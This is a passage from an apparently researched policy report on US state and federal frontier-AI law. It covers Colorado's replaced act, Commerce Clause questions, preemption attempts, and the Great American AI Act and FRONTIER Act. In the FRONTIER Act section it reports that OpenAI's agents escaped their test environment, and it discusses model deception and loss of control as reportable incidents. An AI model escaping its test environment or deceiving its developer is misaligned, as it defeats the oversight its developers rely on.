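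Colorado replaced the act on May 14. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged and may make some or all of its claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. The Justice Department's claims seem especially likely to be moot because the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI could still object to the new law's disclosure duties or its reach outside Colorado. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) described the challenge as still pending after the replacement. There is no reported ruling on the merits of the Commerce Clause claim.

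### Which facts would decide a frontier case?

The outcome of a challenge to a frontier law would depend heavily on where the developer works, whom it serves, and what the state requires it to do. The outcomes given for the hypothetical cases below are estimates based on *Ross*, and no court has decided any of them.

| Hypothetical rule | Who has the better Commerce Clause argument? |
|---|---|
| California makes a San Francisco developer report on a model it uses internally | California, because the work happens in the state |
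| California makes a Texas developer publish a framework for a model it offers to Californians | Probably California, because the duty is light and the company serves its residents |
| California makes a Texas developer report on a model that never leaves its Texas offices | Probably the developer |
| California orders a Texas developer to stop training a model | The developer, unless the state can show a serious threat to Californians |
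| Two states require incompatible changes to the same nationwide model | The developer, though *Ross* left open which law would have to yield |

A developer would need evidence of what it spends to comply, whether it could comply for one state alone, and whether the law changes the model or only the paperwork. xAI's defeat before Judge Bernal suggests that general warnings about innovation won't be enough. California would want to show that incident reports or published frameworks had led someone to prevent harm.

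Some critics would rather not depend on this evidence. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes a separate constitutional principle against state laws that obstruct a national approach to AI. Frazier derives it from more than a century of Supreme Court decisions but acknowledges that it has never had a name. A judge who accepted the principle could strike down state AI laws more readily than *Ross* seems to allow.

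The stricter California bills for 2027 would be legally riskier than SB 53. AB 1 would let the state suspend a model's training, which is a much heavier burden than publishing a document. California could defend such an order against a company working in San Francisco, but would have more trouble enforcing it against one in Texas. A company could therefore move the work out of state to escape the development rules that California has the clearest power to impose.

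## Can Washington replace the state laws, and with what?

Congress can displace state AI laws whatever the courts decide about the dormant Commerce Clause, because it has its own power to regulate interstate commerce. It has repeatedly considered doing so since spring 2025 but has enacted nothing. President Trump has pressured states through an executive order, but he can't repeal their laws. In 2025 Republicans wanted to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules, but by November 2026 the leading House bill would have regulated frontier developers more strictly than California does, and its main Democratic sponsor wanted to let states go further.

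### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but spared laws that made AI easier to adopt. That wording covered hiring rules and chatbot laws as well as rules for frontier developers.

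Supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the 100-member Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that a later attempt outside reconciliation would need 60 votes and so some support from both parties. Every provision in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money.

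The moratorium failed because Republicans disagreed about it. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. The compromise had already collapsed, and Cruz, who had led the effort, voted for removal too. The vote is better evidence that senators wouldn't accept a long ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them.

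### A second attempt in the defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In September, a leading advocate testified at a House subcommittee hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", according to the reading list in Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. Supporters see the California effect itself as a reason for Congress to act, since Americans elsewhere can't vote in California.

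Republican leaders hoped to attach a new moratorium to the annual defence bill. State officials from both parties objected, as Whitford (2025) reported in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*. Connecticut's James Maroney, who had organised the multistate working group on AI, told Whitford that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicted that the attempt would probably fail, and Republicans dropped the language in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then announced that he would sign an executive order instead, Courier Newsroom reported.

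### What the executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It gives federal agencies four ways to act against state AI laws, and each depends on a power the agency already has.

| Tool | What the order directs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Justice Department lawyers challenge state AI laws in court | A judge must find that the law violates the Constitution or a federal law |
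| List of burdensome laws | The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state AI laws | The list has no legal force of its own |
| Funding conditions | The Commerce Department withholds some broadband money from states with onerous laws, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | Agencies can add only conditions that Congress has allowed |
| Agency action | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state rules on what AI says | Agencies can displace state law only within the powers Congress gave them |

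SB 53 is more vulnerable to some of these tools than to others. The order directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and most of SB 53's duties are disclosures. The FTC's part matters much less, because SB 53 doesn't dictate what a model outputs. An FCC standard could in theory replace SB 53's reporting requirements, but Congress created that agency to regulate communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and a court might well doubt that its authority covers how a company tests an AI model.

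Broadband money gives Washington little leverage over California. The broadband programme, BEAD, allocated the state about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of its annual budget. The order threatens only the part left over after companies have built the networks. A poorer state with a large rural population would have more to lose.

The task force's main result is the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, which may have led the state to replace its 2024 act sooner. The order also called for legislative recommendations, which the White House published in March 2026. None of the order's tools has displaced a frontier AI law. SB 53 remains in force, and Illinois enacted its stricter law seven months after Trump signed the order.

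The order may have had more effect on bills that failed, such as Utah's frontier bill, than on those that passed. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont still signed a broad AI law despite a trade group's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal pressure seems to work best on legislators who share the president's party.

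### The White House asks Congress for a light standard

In its recommendations of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States could not regulate AI development, on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, as well as their zoning powers over data centres and control over their own use of AI.

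The division is close to the one between rules on development and rules on use, and SB 53 would be among the laws preempted. The interstate argument is a reasonable case for national rules on a model that a developer trains once and serves everywhere, but it doesn't explain why those rules should be light.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two other members of each party joined them. The bill would block state laws and impose federal duties on frontier developers, most of them taken from those laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists a published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days,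 or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

The reports would go to CAISI, the federal centre that already tests models for national security risks. The draft would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would also license independent verification organisations. A large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The organisation would check the developer's compliance and judge whether it was reducing catastrophic risk enough. Illinois's audits cover only compliance.

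Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued. A 30-day breach could therefore cost a company $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a California court treated it as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws could still be harsher when a company commits several violations in one day.

The draft is weaker than SB 53 in two ways. Its definition of an incident leaves out a model that deceives its developer. It also exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas SB 53 makes every frontier developer report incidents. If the draft displaced SB 53, a well-funded start-up with $30 million in revenue could train a frontier model and have no duty to report a loss of control. However, the draft would make larger developers report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, which California doesn't require.

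In return, for three years states could not enforce any law that "specifically" regulates the development of AI models. They could still enforce general laws and rules on how people offer or use AI, and people could still sue for damages. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft's text does not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also preempt AB 2013 (California's law on training data) and part of a law on labelling AI content. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where the line between development and deployment would fall.

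The draft met resistance from both parties. The House Democrats' commission on AI thought it fell short, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The sponsors had expected to revise the draft, and seven weeks later they introduced a different bill.

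### The FRONTIER Act

The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out on July 23, 2026, the same week the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, said a system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and called this the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

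*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) fixes both of the draft's weaknesses. It covers deception again and sets no minimum revenue for a frontier developer. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one, so the attack on Hugging Face would have been much easier to classify than it is under SB 53.

The bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A large developer is one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also need a licensed organisation to assess continually whether the benefits of their models outweighed the catastrophic risk.

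A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets developers comply by promising very little. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

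The bill narrows the draft's preemption to outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. It expressly protects state laws on children's safety and on government use of AI. But it drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent.

### How much of SB 53 would survive?

The answers below apply the wording of each proposal to SB 53. No court has interpreted either text.

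| Part of SB 53 | Under the June draft | Under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Displaced | Displaced |
| Report with each new model | Probably displaced, though California could call it a rule on offering a model | Displaced |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Probably displaced | Displaced |
| Incident reports | Probably displaced, at least for incidents during development | Displaced |
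| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protections | Unclear, but a federal version would apply | Probably survive |
| CalCompute, the public computing cluster | Survives | Survives |

State whistleblower protections would probably survive the July bill because they aren't among its three subjects. The bill has no whistleblower protections of its own, so the state ones would matter more than under the draft. California's law on training data would probably survive too, since the bill blocks only disclosure requirements related to catastrophic risk.

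The July bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could also argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new, because the law has been in force since January 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors clearly meant to cover them. But a judge who put the statute's words ahead of the summary might still side with California.

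General laws, including those behind California's suit against OpenAI, would survive both proposals.

Read literally, the July bill's three subjects would also block the mildest powers in California's 2027 bills while leaving room for the strongest. The July bill would block AB 1's faster incident reports and state-assigned evaluators, but it doesn't mention state orders to suspend a model or the limits SB 27 would allow on the computing power a developer devotes to research. A company would argue that such orders are impliedly preempted because they conflict with the federal emergency system, and it might win. Congress could avoid the dispute by settling the question in the bill's text.

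### Who wants one national rule, and why

The most common argument for a single national rule is that a patchwork of state laws slows American companies and helps China. To quantify part of this, the chief economist of CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

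Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz emphasise start-ups, which can't afford to follow many sets of rules. But the laws that cost start-ups most are those on chatbots and hiring. Both House proposals would leave most of these laws in place, so they would do little for start-ups.

OpenAI's proposals for federal rules have become more demanding. In March 2025 it asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with a federal agency. By July 2026 it wanted national rules built on the core duties, including independent audits, that it promotes in the states through reverse federalism. Both House proposals are fairly close to OpenAI's, although the Secretary of Commerce's power to halt a model goes well beyond what OpenAI describes.

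Safety groups split over the House proposals. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. His group ran advertisements against the draft in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify blocking the states.

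The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The July bill moved toward both. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he noted that it still had flaws, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge also came to support the bill once it left privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trahan's office had an interest in publicising supporters, but these changes of position suggest that much of the opposition was to how many state laws the bill would preempt and how weak the federal replacement was.

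For governors and attorneys general, the concern is their own authority. In *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, Whittaker describes Republican members of Congress as reluctant to override rules their own states have passed, and governors as defending those rules against the White House. A better federal safety standard wouldn't fully satisfy them. Letting attorneys general enforce it would help, though the July bill limits that power too. If the Justice Department sued over a violation, the bill would put a state's case over the same violation on hold, so a weak federal settlement might prevent a stronger state one.

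### A ceiling, a floor or a ceiling that expires

The choice between these designs affects companies and states differently over time. Suppose that on July 1, 2027, Congress enacted a 15-day deadline for ordinary incident reports. New York's deadline is 72 hours. California might want to assign its own evaluators to developers.

| Federal design | New York's deadline in 2028 | New York's deadline in 2031 | Could California assign evaluators? |
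|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 15 days | 15 days | No |
| Floor | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes |
| Three-year ceiling | 15 days | 72 hours, if New York has kept its law | From July 2030 |

A permanent ceiling gives companies the most certainty, but it makes everyone depend on Congress to correct mistakes. The July bill, for example, lets the Under Secretary raise the computation and spending thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, as Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to those models, and states could not fill the gap in the three subjects the bill covers.

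A federal floor avoids this but leaves companies with the differences among state laws that they complain about. It also requires a way to tell which state rules are stricter than the federal one. A 24-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but a rule that requires different information, or reports to a different office, may be neither stricter nor more lenient, and courts would have to decide whether it remains in force.

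The Center for American Progress recommends the Clean Air Act as a model, since its federal standards set a baseline that states can exceed. The Act works this way for factories, but for new cars it allows only two sets of rules, the federal government's and California's. Congress could copy that arrangement for AI developers instead, but it would have to give California a special status that many Republicans would hate.

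As a compromise, Congress could set a ceiling that expires. States would get their powers back unless Congress renewed it, which would give Congress a reason to review how its own rules had worked. But temporary bars can be extended. In 1998 Congress stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Even three years is a long time in AI, about as long as the period from ChatGPT's release to SB 53's first month in force.

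History gives some support to a narrow federal rule. A Carnegie Endowment review of earlier technologies (2025) found that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties and that Congress rarely takes over an entire policy area. It also found that differences between state laws don't usually justify preemption unless the industry has a truly national market. Frontier models meet that condition better than almost any other product. The case for acting quickly is weaker, because the three state laws are still similar enough for a developer to comply with all of them, although AB 1 could change that.

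The strength of the federal rules matters more than their design. A ceiling with compulsory audits and a capable regulator could protect Californians better than SB 53 does now, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have left them with no protection. Even a strong ceiling would be a risk for states, because a later administration could neglect to enforce it. This risk applies to the June and July proposals, which both rely heavily on appointees of the Secretary of Commerce.

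### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In late 2025, several senior Democrats told Courier Newsroom that a national AI standard would be a first-year priority if they won the House. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted that Democrats would refuse sweeping preemption unless it came with strong federal protections for privacy and civil rights. A bill that blocks state AI laws and offers little in return now has almost no chance of passing Congress.

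On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that changes its preemption to a floor, which states could exceed. The bill was originally meant to displace SB 53, but under this change the stricter parts of SB 53 could survive, and California would remain free to pass AB 1. According to the notice from Targeted News Service, the full text will follow. Trahan had not released it by the end of the month, so nobody can yet tell how the bill would decide which law is more protective.

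The bill may lose some Republican support because of the change. Obernolte's office had promised a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws, and a floor doesn't provide one. Most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He has little reason to sign a bill that adds federal duties and leaves the state laws standing, and Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers.

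Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, had argued that the best time for a deal would be just after the midterms, before the next primaries make compromise harder. One possible bargain would pair strict federal duties with a ceiling that covers only a few subjects and expires on a set date. It would combine parts of the June and July proposals and give each side something it couldn't pass alone.

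Congress can draw on dozens of unfinished AI bills that its members had introduced by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On January 4, California's legislature starts its main work on AB 1.
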